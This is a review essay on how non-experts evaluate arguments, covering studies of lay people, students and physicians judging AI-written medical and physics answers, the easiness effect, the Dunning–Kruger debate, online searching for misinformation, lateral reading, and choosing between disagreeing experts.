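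The same is true of the fault called affirming the consequent. Suppose a doctor argues that heart attacks raise troponin and this patient's troponin is high, so he has had a heart attack. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, and a student of logic could say so without knowing what troponin is. But the result may still be strong evidence. How strong depends on how often troponin rises for other reasons, such as kidney disease or an infection of the heart muscle. In the terms of Hahn and Oaksford's account, logic can't supply the likelihood ratio. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* notes that formal evaluation isn't sufficient for everyday arguments.

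Some rules are narrower than logic but broader than the facts of a single field. The rule that a study needs a control group applies in medicine, psychology and agriculture, and so does the warning about interviewers who know what result to expect. Someone who learned these rules in one science could use them in another. The judges with scientific training in Kovera and McAuliff's study may have done this when they marked down the confounded experiment on sexualized advertisements. Ennis thought the word "subject" was too vague to settle cases like this. Such rules may be the most useful for a novice to learn, since they apply to many fields and few people pick them up from everyday life.

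How much a general skill helps also depends on which flaws a person meets. Suppose training raises a novice's success at catching blunt fallacies from 58% to 76%, the rates for the students and the scientists, but he still catches only 20% (an invented figure) of flaws that depend on special knowledge. If half of the unsound arguments he meets contain blunt fallacies, training raises the share he catches from 39% to 48%. If only one in ten does, the share rises from 24% to 26%. Careful speakers tend to avoid contradictions and circular reasoning, so this training won't help with most of their unsound arguments.

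General training can also teach people what to ask. *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (2018) observes that Toulmin's model gives readers few tools for judging how good an argument is, and recommends teaching a set of questions for each common type of argument. For an argument that relies on a test result, one might ask how often the test is wrong. A patient who had learned this would be better off than one who accepted that his recording was normal, because he could ask how many people with heart attacks have a normal first recording. The doctor would then have to give a figure or admit that she didn't know it. But if she told him it was one in a thousand, he would have no way of knowing that this was far too low.

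## Who catches the errors in answers written by AI?

The patient with chest pain could instead ask a chatbot his question about first recordings, but he would be no better able to spot a wrong answer. He would also learn little from how well the answer was written, because chatbots write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Researchers have begun to test how well lay people, students and physicians notice these errors.

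### Moles and melanomas

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 people without medical training. They all read a short guide to the signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, such as an asymmetrical shape, an irregular border and uneven color. Each person then judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanomas or ordinary moles. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in August 2026.

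In the main comparison, people first answered alone, then saw an AI model's diagnosis and answered again. The model was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two. Some people saw only the diagnosis and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation.

A different model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reason for that diagnosis to a lay person. So when the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V wrote an argument for a false conclusion.

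People were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% of the time with the AI's help. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Diagnosis and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Diagnosis and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Diagnosis and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

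Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study, gives the changes in accuracy with written explanations as about 13% and 21%. These are percentage points. Compared with working alone, people's accuracy rose by about 13 points when the AI was right and fell by about 21 when it was wrong. About two thirds of each change also occurred when people saw only the diagnosis. The explanation itself raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6 or 7 when it was wrong. Either of these differences could be due to chance on its own, but written explanations did significantly widen the gap between people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

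The larger figure for wrong diagnoses doesn't mean people found bad explanations more persuasive than good ones. Suppose people working alone were right about 70% of the time on both kinds of photograph. They would already agree with 70% of the AI's right diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones, so it could change their minds on only 30% of the photographs it got right, but on 70% of those it got wrong. On these assumptions, the AI with a written explanation corrected about 45% of the answers it could have corrected and spoiled about 30% of those it could have spoiled. This would suggest that people had some ability to resist wrong advice, though not much. The photographs the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, which would change these figures.

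Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described signs that weren't in the photograph. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the reason given in the explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Anyone could see this, and the participants had just learned from the guide that melanomas tend to be asymmetrical. But harmless moles of this kind are often asymmetrical too, so the reason is much weaker than it sounds, and the participants hadn't learned how often this happens.

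Lay people seem to have paid little attention to how good the explanations were. Three dermatologists scored each explanation for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right, people gained more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poorly chosen photographs. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that lay people even found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

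Given the changes in the last row of the table, lay people would have done worse with the AI than alone if it had been right less than about 61% of the time. The lay people took part in 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, but those models may also defend their remaining mistakes more persuasively.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to rate answers to health questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had rated the AI answers as high or low in accuracy. The participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice.

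### Physicians and medical students

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: to name the disease in each photograph, entering up to three possibilities. Working alone, the physicians put the right disease first 11.5% of the time. With the AI's help, this rose by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

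Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know. This is much the same idea as content vigilance. For someone with less experience, Xu said, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". A physician with a diagnosis already in mind can compare the AI's reasons with it, while a lay person may use those reasons to form an opinion.

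That account is plausible, but the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence for it. They were right only about one time in nine on their own, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician could also have deferred to the AI without becoming less accurate, by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another. This could easily happen with dozens of possible diseases, but not with the two answers the lay people had to choose from.

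The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After they adjusted for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was about 7 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

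These differences suggest that knowledge helps people catch the AI's errors, but not necessarily that it makes them less trusting. Each participant saw only two or three photographs that the AI had misdiagnosed. Someone who would have misdiagnosed them all without help counts as deferential even if he ignored the AI. The same problem affects Zewe's report that the most deferential people were also the least accurate without the AI. Some of them may have deferred because they were unsure, and others may have made the same mistakes as the AI on their own.

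Written explanations raised physicians' accuracy by 18 points, compared with 26 for the diagnosis alone, though this difference could be due to chance. The explanations also seem to have helped physicians judge their own accuracy, since their confidence correlated with it at .49, compared with .08 when they worked alone. Lay people's confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy when they read explanations of wrong diagnoses. Perhaps a weak explanation makes a physician suitably less sure but reassures a lay person.

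### What physics students notice

People's knowledge also varies within a subject they are studying. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, tested the effect of this soon after the release of ChatGPT. They gave 102 first- and second-year physics students three questions with four answers each, and told them that ChatGPT had written all the answers. In fact, the researchers had written one answer to each question, which was correct and complete. ChatGPT had written the other three, which were all wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading.

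The first question was about rolling motion, and most of the students had seen it and its solution a few weeks earlier. For the second, they had to apply what they had recently learned about waves. The third was an unfamiliar question about why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water collect in the middle after someone stirs the water.

The students rated the correct answer as the most accurate for the first two questions. For the third, they rated one of ChatGPT's faulty answers as just as accurate. They saw little difference in how well the answers were written, so the writing can't have helped them much. The more they thought they knew about a question, the more they preferred the correct answer to the faulty ones.

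The scraps collect in the middle because the glass slows the water at the bottom. The water higher up still spins fast, which makes the pressure higher near the sides of the glass than in the middle. This pressure pushes the slower water at the bottom inward, and the scraps go with it. A student who doesn't know this might expect the spinning water to throw the scraps outward. To judge another explanation, the student would have to work out much of this mechanism, or at least know that friction at the bottom matters.

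The researchers used only one question at each level of difficulty, so the students may have rated ChatGPT's answer to the third question highly in part because it was less obviously wrong than the others. The students also estimated their own knowledge by guessing their exam score, and such guesses are often too high. Even so, the results fit the idea that students recognize a good answer more easily when they know the material.

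*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) reports more encouraging results with a newer model, GPT-5.1. ("Hallucinations" are confident but false outputs.) Deutsch and Oca tested 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions, each with the answer GPT-5.1 had chosen and a brief justification. Two of the four answers were wrong.

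The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong answers and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. Their truth advantage was 71 percentage points, compared with 9 for the Loughborough students who judged proofs. Deutsch and Oca conclude that students don't reliably detect the model's errors, but these students made more mistakes by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. Twelve of the 16 false rejections came from one question about electricity and magnetism.

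The questions came from standard tests of basic concepts, so many students could probably answer them without help. They could then compare their own choice with the model's without having to judge its justification. They also had reason to expect mistakes, because the survey had included a question about their confidence in detecting hallucinations. This may have made them suspicious enough to reject some right answers, though suspicion alone can't explain their large truth advantage.

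Asking GPT-5.1 again would probably not have exposed its mistakes. Deutsch and Oca had asked the model each question 100 times, and on the two questions it got wrong in the survey, it chose the same wrong answer most of the time.

These two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the result, so they don't show that students became better at catching AI errors between 2023 and 2026.

| | Dahlkemper and colleagues | Deutsch and Oca |
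|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 physics students in their first two years | 38 engineering students with relevant coursework |
| AI system | ChatGPT, January 2023 version | GPT-5.1 |
| Answers | Written explanations, with every AI answer faulty | Multiple-choice answers with brief reasons, half of them right |
| Task | Rate each answer on five-point scales | Say whether each answer is correct |

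Ratings also can't show how often students accept faulty answers, because a student might give one four out of five for accuracy and still not believe it. All of ChatGPT's answers in the earlier study, from 2023, were flawed, so that study can't show how often students would have rejected a correct one.

Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often were worse at judging its answers (a correlation of −.36). Frequent use might make students less careful, or weaker students might use AI more. With only four questions per student, neither explanation has much support yet.

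Deutsch and Oca describe research by Kabir and colleagues on ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. More than half of the answers were wrong, and the programmers who took part missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

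Many AI systems now cite sources so that users can check their answers. In principle, this should help people who can't judge an answer from memory. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how citing sources affects people who know the subject well. The 46 participants were physicians in dermatology, and 33 had finished their specialist training at least four years earlier.

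Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering a question alone, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and answers from the passages it finds. The physician also saw the cited passages and had to judge whether each one supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Physicians could then keep or change their original answer.

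CORA's help raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Who was right at first | What the physician did | No passage seemed to support CORA | At least one passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Changed to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
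| The physician | Kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, the physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Without such a passage, they nearly always kept it.

A passage can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose an AI system is asked how to treat rosacea, a common skin condition, in a pregnant woman, and it recommends the antibiotic doxycycline, citing a guideline that recommends the drug for rosacea. The guideline is right about most patients, but doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, which the cited passage might not mention. Like the argument from a single normal electrocardiogram, this one fails because of what it leaves out. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question.

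The physicians' judgments of the passages were of some use. They thought the passages supported CORA in 71% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 48% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. But the difference is small for people with their training, and once they thought a passage supported CORA, they usually accepted its answer.

The evidence on wrong advice comes from only 48 decisions. The physicians also decided which passages were supportive, so we can't be sure the passages changed their minds. A physician who was unsure of an answer might have been more likely both to see a passage as supporting CORA and to switch. To find out, researchers would have to assign supportive and misleading passages at random, as Chanda and colleagues suggest. They would also need to show some physicians no citations.

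These results make the steady accuracy of Xu's physicians less reassuring. Chanda's physicians were right 71% of the time on their own, so they had much more accuracy to lose than Xu's. When they had the right answer and CORA was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. The two groups faced different tasks and AI systems, but physicians who seem to resist bad advice may sometimes just have few right answers to give up.

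### When deferring is reasonable

The physicians in Chanda's study would have done better if they had deferred more. In the 219 cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, CORA was right in 171. Always switching to CORA's answer in these cases would have made the physicians right 78% of the time, but they ended up right only 64% of the time. Even when they gave up a right answer for a wrong one from CORA that seemed to have support, they were deferring to a source that was usually more accurate than they were. The lay people in Xu's study also ended up less accurate than the AI they used, which was right on 83% of the photographs.

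Someone who only wants the best available answer may do well to trust a system that is usually right, particularly on a subject they don't know. But they need some reason to think it is usually right on questions like theirs. GPT-5.1 was right 76% of the time on the mechanics questions that Deutsch and Oca gave it, but only 57% on those about electricity and magnetism. A student who had learned to trust it on mechanics could easily have trusted it too much on electricity and magnetism.

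Some of the raters whose verdicts companies use to train AI have the job of finding its errors, and they can't do that by deferring to it. A rater who accepted every answer from a system that was right 83% of the time would be right just as often but would catch none of its errors.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Physicians may catch fewer errors if they see the AI's answer before they have thought about the question. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's diagnosis first and asked others to give their own first. The share of lay people who deferred to the AI was about 8 percentage points higher when they saw its diagnosis first. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share was 19 points higher. The physicians whose accuracy had held steady when the AI was wrong had all given their own diagnosis first.

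The evidence for this is weaker than Columbia DBMI suggests. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the participants, the effect of order was not statistically significant in either group. They divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, so each had only about 19. The order also made no reliable difference to how accurate people were in the end.

Still, there are good reasons to expect the order to matter. A physician who has already made a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's. One who sees the AI's diagnosis first may never think of an alternative, even if she knows enough to, much as people in memory experiments fail to use facts they know. Xu and colleagues suggest that an explanation can also change how people see the photograph. After reading that a mole has an irregular border, they may see an ambiguous border as irregular.

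Xu and colleagues recommend that physicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is probably sensible but not enough. All the physicians in Chanda's study answered first, and many still abandoned right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Answering first also helps less when people know little about the subject. A patient who has never heard of most skin diseases could write down a diagnosis before asking a chatbot, but he would only be comparing the chatbot's answer with his own guess.

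## Do people notice when a question is beyond them, and does looking it up help?

A patient who can't judge his doctor's argument can withhold judgment, ask another doctor or look the matter up. Any of these may serve him better than relying on his own opinion. But he will do them only if he realizes that he can't judge the argument, and looking it up helps only if he can find the right information and recognize it.

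### When a text is easy to read

In 2012, the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave people without medical training short texts arguing for medical claims. Each text had two versions, one full of technical terms and one that used everyday words instead. The issue was equally complex in both, so judging it took the same expertise. Yet after reading the plainer versions, people agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their judgment and felt less need to consult an expert.

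Psychologists call this the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) describes it as having a medium to large influence on how people judge claims. By convention, a medium effect is a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and a large one is 0.8. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the easy version would agree more with the claim about 64% of the time with a medium effect and 71% with a large one, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

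Scharrer and three colleagues found the same thing with real articles in *When science becomes too easy*, published in 2017. Readers were more inclined to agree confidently with articles written for the public than with articles written for experts. They were also less inclined to consult someone more knowledgeable after reading the popular articles, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. The researchers suggest that a simplified account makes readers think they have a fairly complete picture. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* criticized the study for having only 73 participants. The criticism is fair, but other experiments have found the effect with different topics and kinds of text.

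Some of the extra confidence may be reasonable, because readers must be able to follow a text to have any basis for agreeing with it or to look for contradictions. Several of the experiments used made-up claims, so they can't show whether easy texts made readers less accurate. The drop in readers' desire to consult an expert is more worrying, because understanding the words doesn't give them the knowledge to judge the claim.

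Warning readers that a topic is complex, or that people dispute the claim, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The effect was also limited in the 2021 study, which tested 43 students in Germany who firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Easy wording affected their judgment only when the text agreed with that belief. Difficult language and disagreement both seem to remind readers that they may not be able to judge. A reader gets neither reminder from an unsound argument that is plainly worded and fits what he already thinks. Chatbots can explain almost anything in plain words, so their users may seldom get the reminder that difficult language provides.

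### Knowing how well one judges

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who lack a skill often can't tell that they lack it, because they need that same skill to recognize their mistakes. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar, for example, will break it without noticing and won't notice when other people break it. Psychologists call the resulting pattern, in which the weakest performers overrate themselves most, the Dunning–Kruger effect.

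In one experiment, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter got 9.2 questions right but thought they had gotten 12.9. They did better than only about 10% of the students but guessed that they had done better than 61%. The highest-scoring quarter did better than about 89% but guessed 70%.

A few weeks later, the students from these two groups graded five other students' tests. The grades given by the best students correlated with the true scores at .66, compared with .37 for the weakest. After seeing the other tests, the best students raised their estimates of their own rank, because they found that others had done worse than they had assumed. The weakest students saw better answers than their own but did not lower their estimates.

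Kruger and Dunning also gave 140 students ten versions of the Wason selection task, a card puzzle that few people solve alone. The lowest-scoring quarter thought they had solved 5.5 of the ten but had solved 0.3. Half of all the students then took a course in logic that lasted about ten minutes, and everyone went back over their own answers and marked each one right or wrong. In the lowest-scoring quarter, students who had taken the course judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. Those who had taken the course lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The students found out how badly they had done by learning how to do the task, so the method is little help to someone trying to decide whether he needs to learn it.

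### The statistical objection

Krueger and Mueller objected in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) that much the same pattern would appear even if everyone were equally good at assessing themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did on a test, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile because people generally think they are better than average. The lowest-scoring quarter are at about the 12th percentile, so they overestimate themselves by 53 points. The highest-scoring quarter are at about the 88th, so they underestimate themselves by 23. In the grammar test, the errors were 51 and 19.

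Luck adds to the pattern. A student who guesses wrong on a few questions may score lower than usual. If she estimates her score from what she knows, she seems to overrate herself. When researchers use the same test to pick out the weakest students and to measure how far they overrate themselves, they count some bad luck as overconfidence. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied that the effect survives when researchers allow for luck. In one study, researchers sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of their scores on the exam they were estimating. The effect weakened but did not disappear. Sorting this way accounts for luck, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that everybody makes roughly the same optimistic guess.

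Dunning also cites a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients. Of the 36 who failed the test, only three realized it before they saw a video of themselves, and 17 did afterwards. This doesn't show that the failing students were worse at assessing themselves than their classmates, because the result would be similar if everyone in the class had expected to pass.

Asking people how confident they are in each answer gives a better test. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, had 151 students and graduates choose which of two shapes completed a pattern. The researchers used 48 puzzles to measure skill, then gave 90 more and asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 4 after each. The weakest participants overrated their overall performance the most, as usual, but they were less confident than the strongest on individual puzzles. Everyone had similarly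 low confidence in their wrong answers. The strongest participants were much more confident in their right answers, while the weakest were hardly more confident in theirs.

McIntosh and colleagues argue that the weakest participants had less information for judging their own answers. Someone who can't work out a puzzle can't know whether his guess was correct, and these participants used the information they had as well as the strongest did. On this view, the Dunning–Kruger pattern comes from differences in performance and is poor evidence about self-knowledge.

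Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, reached a conclusion closer to the original one. They repeated the grammar test and a test of logical reasoning with about 3,500 people each, then compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. In both, people combine their prior opinion of their ability with their impression of how each question went. One model assumes everyone is equally likely to misjudge whether an answer was right, and the other assumes weaker performers misjudge this more often.

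The model that included the difference fitted better on both tests. In its best version for logical reasoning, someone who got everything wrong had a 50% chance of misjudging their own answer, compared with 35% for someone who got everything right. For grammar, the chance fell from 45% to 35%. These are model estimates, because the analysis used only people's guesses about their total scores. They suggest that even the best performers were often unsure how they had done.

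Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also explain the effect without assuming that poor performers have any special lack of insight, while *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that a well-known result against the effect probably came from how the researchers recoded their data. Despite this dispute, McIntosh's and Jansen's groups agree that people who are bad at a task are also worse at telling which of their answers are right, which is the point that matters most for a novice. McIntosh's experiment did not support the popular idea that these people are more confident than experts.

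A novice who knows he is weak in a subject can decline every question about it, but he will find it harder to pick out the ones he would get right. Letting raters skip questions they feel unsure about should therefore work less well for novices, because their confidence is a less reliable sign of whether they are right.

People seem to be most overconfident when they have a mistaken theory. In Dunning's example, £100 invested for 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year, grows to £265, but people who assume it grows by the same amount each year answer £200 and feel sure of it. People with no theory are more aware that they don't know. Similarly, the patient with chest pain would probably ask for help if someone handed him his electrocardiogram to read. He is less likely to ask whether heart pain can ease after an antacid, because he thinks he already knows. This may also help explain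 the finding, described in Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2023), that a little knowledge of science can make people overconfident.

### Half an hour on the web

People who realize that a question is beyond them often search for the answer. Rein and colleagues tested how well this works with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard for outsiders to answer by searching. Highly skilled people from outside the field then tried to answer them with unrestricted access to the web, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average.

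*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders got 34% right, when guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Specialists who had doctorates in the field, or were working toward them, got 65%, or 74% after discounting problems that they identified in retrospect. If each person knew or worked out a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, the expected score would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, the outsiders knew or worked out about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%, using their 65% score.

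The outsiders could presumably find plenty of relevant facts. But a chemistry question might ask what a molecule becomes after four reactions in a row, and nobody has written a page about that particular sequence. Even if a textbook describes each reaction, the reader still has to know which part of this molecule will react first and how that changes the next step.

These results show how little searching can help when specialists design questions to be hard to look up. Most things that people look up are far easier to find. The comparison also doesn't include outsiders without web access, so we can't tell how much searching helped them. A harder subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond, is even less suitable for comparing specialists with outsiders, because it includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

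GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when Rein and colleagues released the benchmark, but leading AI models have since outscored the specialists. An outsider who spent half an hour searching to check such a model's answers would be far less accurate than the model, so when the two disagreed, the outsider would usually be wrong.

### Searching for false news

News stories should be easier to check than graduate chemistry. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in which people in the United States judged whether recent news articles were true. The researchers encouraged or required some of them to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers also judged the articles in the first experiment, and the researchers took their most common verdict as correct.

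In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. It also tended to make them more likely to believe true ones, although this increase was not statistically significant in the second and fourth experiments. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Subtracting the change for false or misleading articles from the change for true ones gives the change in truth advantage, again applied to single claims.

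| Experiment | False articles judged true | True articles judged true | Change in truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As in 2, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As in 2, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15 | +4 |

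Searching made people more willing to believe what they read, but it didn't consistently make them better at telling true articles from false ones. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed their answer to "false". Some of this may be because people saw the article twice, since repetition can make a claim seem truer. In the first and fifth experiments, which avoided that problem by comparing separate groups, searching improved people's judgments of true articles slightly more than it worsened their judgments of false ones.

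In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people searched for and found. When they searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15% for a true article. People who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites believed it about as often as people who hadn't searched, so even good results don't seem to have helped. This comparison can't establish cause, because people's own search terms affected their results.

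The search results depended heavily on what people typed. When people pasted in the false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID policies. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so people who searched for it mostly found sites that do.

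People with weaker digital skills were more likely to copy the headline or address. Knowing little about a subject could have a similar effect, since a novice may have no words for it except those in the claim he is checking. An economist checking the famine story might search for crop forecasts or grain prices instead.

Searching can also make people more skeptical. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the internet, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos, which may have influenced what they looked for. To tell whether searching made them better judges, we would also need to know how it changed their ratings of accurate videos.

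### Leaving the page

Some people do search well, even on subjects they haven't studied. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates to think aloud while assessing live websites, and watched them work.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two organizations of children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes a leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 60% of the students preferred the College's.

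The fact-checkers left the College's page after about half a minute on average to see what other sites said about the organization. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. Most of the historians stayed and read closely, as they would with a document in an archive. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references and generally took them as a good sign. The dermatologists in Chanda's study similarly trusted an AI's answer when it came with a citation that seemed to support it.

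One fact-checker spent only eight seconds on the College's page before looking up the organization. When he returned, he noticed a phrase about not singling out any group, which he took as a hint that schools should not give gay pupils special protection. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. Searching had given him a background belief he could use to check the content.

In another task, participants assessed a website arguing that a higher minimum wage would raise food prices and cost jobs. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels was behind the site, through an institute that described its research as nonpartisan. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, in about three and a half minutes on average, compared with six of the historians and 40% of the students. One historian searched for little more than the site's name and got a page of results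 from the organization she was investigating.

The fact-checkers succeeded without being pediatricians or economists, so a general skill made up for some missing knowledge of the subject. That skill worked because the tasks depended on who was behind each site. A lobbying firm for restaurants has a motive to exaggerate the harm from a higher minimum wage, but it could still be right. To find out, a reader would have to judge the research on wages and jobs, which the fact-checkers didn't need to do. Lateral reading would also be less useful for catching a mistake by an honest, well-regarded source.

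### What a search can supply

Suppose the patient with chest pain searches for "can you have a heart attack with a normal ECG". He should soon find a page from a hospital or medical charity explaining that this is possible and that doctors also test for troponin. He would then have the warrant he lacked, and he could ask his doctor about the test. This search works because he asked about the link between the reason and the conclusion, and many reliable sites answer that question directly. If he searched for "chest pain went away after antacid indigestion", he might find only pages about indigestion, just as people who searched for "engineered famine" found pages that supported the article.

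Searching would help him less if his troponin were slightly raised and he also had kidney disease. Like the outsiders who attempted GPQA, he could look up each fact but not work out what they mean together. For that, he would need to know how high troponin usually is in patients like him and how fast it should change during a heart attack.

A chatbot could put them together for him, and might well do it correctly, but he couldn't judge that answer either. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that when AI provides complete solutions, people tend to accept plausible ones unless something prompts them to question their own judgment. It also reports small to moderate declines in how well people judge their own performance when they routinely leave work to AI, though heavy users may differ from other people in other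 ways.

The patient could ask the chatbot to list the facts behind its answer and then look up each one on a site he has reason to trust. That way he could confirm that kidney disease can raise troponin. He still couldn't tell whether the chatbot had left out a fact that would change the answer, because he wouldn't know to search for it.

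## Can a novice judge by listening to experts who disagree?

The patient with slightly raised troponin and kidney disease couldn't tell whether a chatbot had left out an important fact, but a doctor might notice. Suppose he sees two doctors. The first says that his kidney disease explains the troponin and he can go home, and the second says that he should stay for more tests. He hears objections he couldn't have raised himself, but he has to choose between two people who know far more than he does.

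### Trusting reasons one cannot assess

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) asks how a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. He believed that relativity physics was correct, but his struggles with first-year calculus suggested he might never be able to follow the evidence. He answers that a layman can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim. This is an odd kind of reason because it isn't evidence for the claim itself, so the case for relativity gets no stronger when a layman learns that physicists have good reasons to believe it.

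Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred. A patient might expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent. He can ask other doctors about her, but then he is relying on them.

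This advice is hard to follow when the experts disagree. Hardwig mentions a patient who gets conflicting medical opinions only in a footnote, where he calls the problem of finding the best experts "often excruciating". He insists only that the patient should not make his own diagnosis.

### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the problem Hardwig set aside. He distinguishes two ways a novice could learn from hearing experts argue. One is to follow the argument, which means having good grounds to believe both that its premises are true and that they support its conclusion. This rarely works, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. When one expert says the evidence strongly supports her conclusion and the other denies it, the novice is also badly placed to decide who is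 right.

The other way is to infer who knows more from how the two perform. Suppose the second doctor answers everything the first one says, but he never answers her objections. The patient can't tell whether her answers are correct. But a good explanation is that she knows more, and if she does, she is more likely to be right. Goldman thinks quick and smooth replies may also be a sign of knowledge, though a much weaker one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject.

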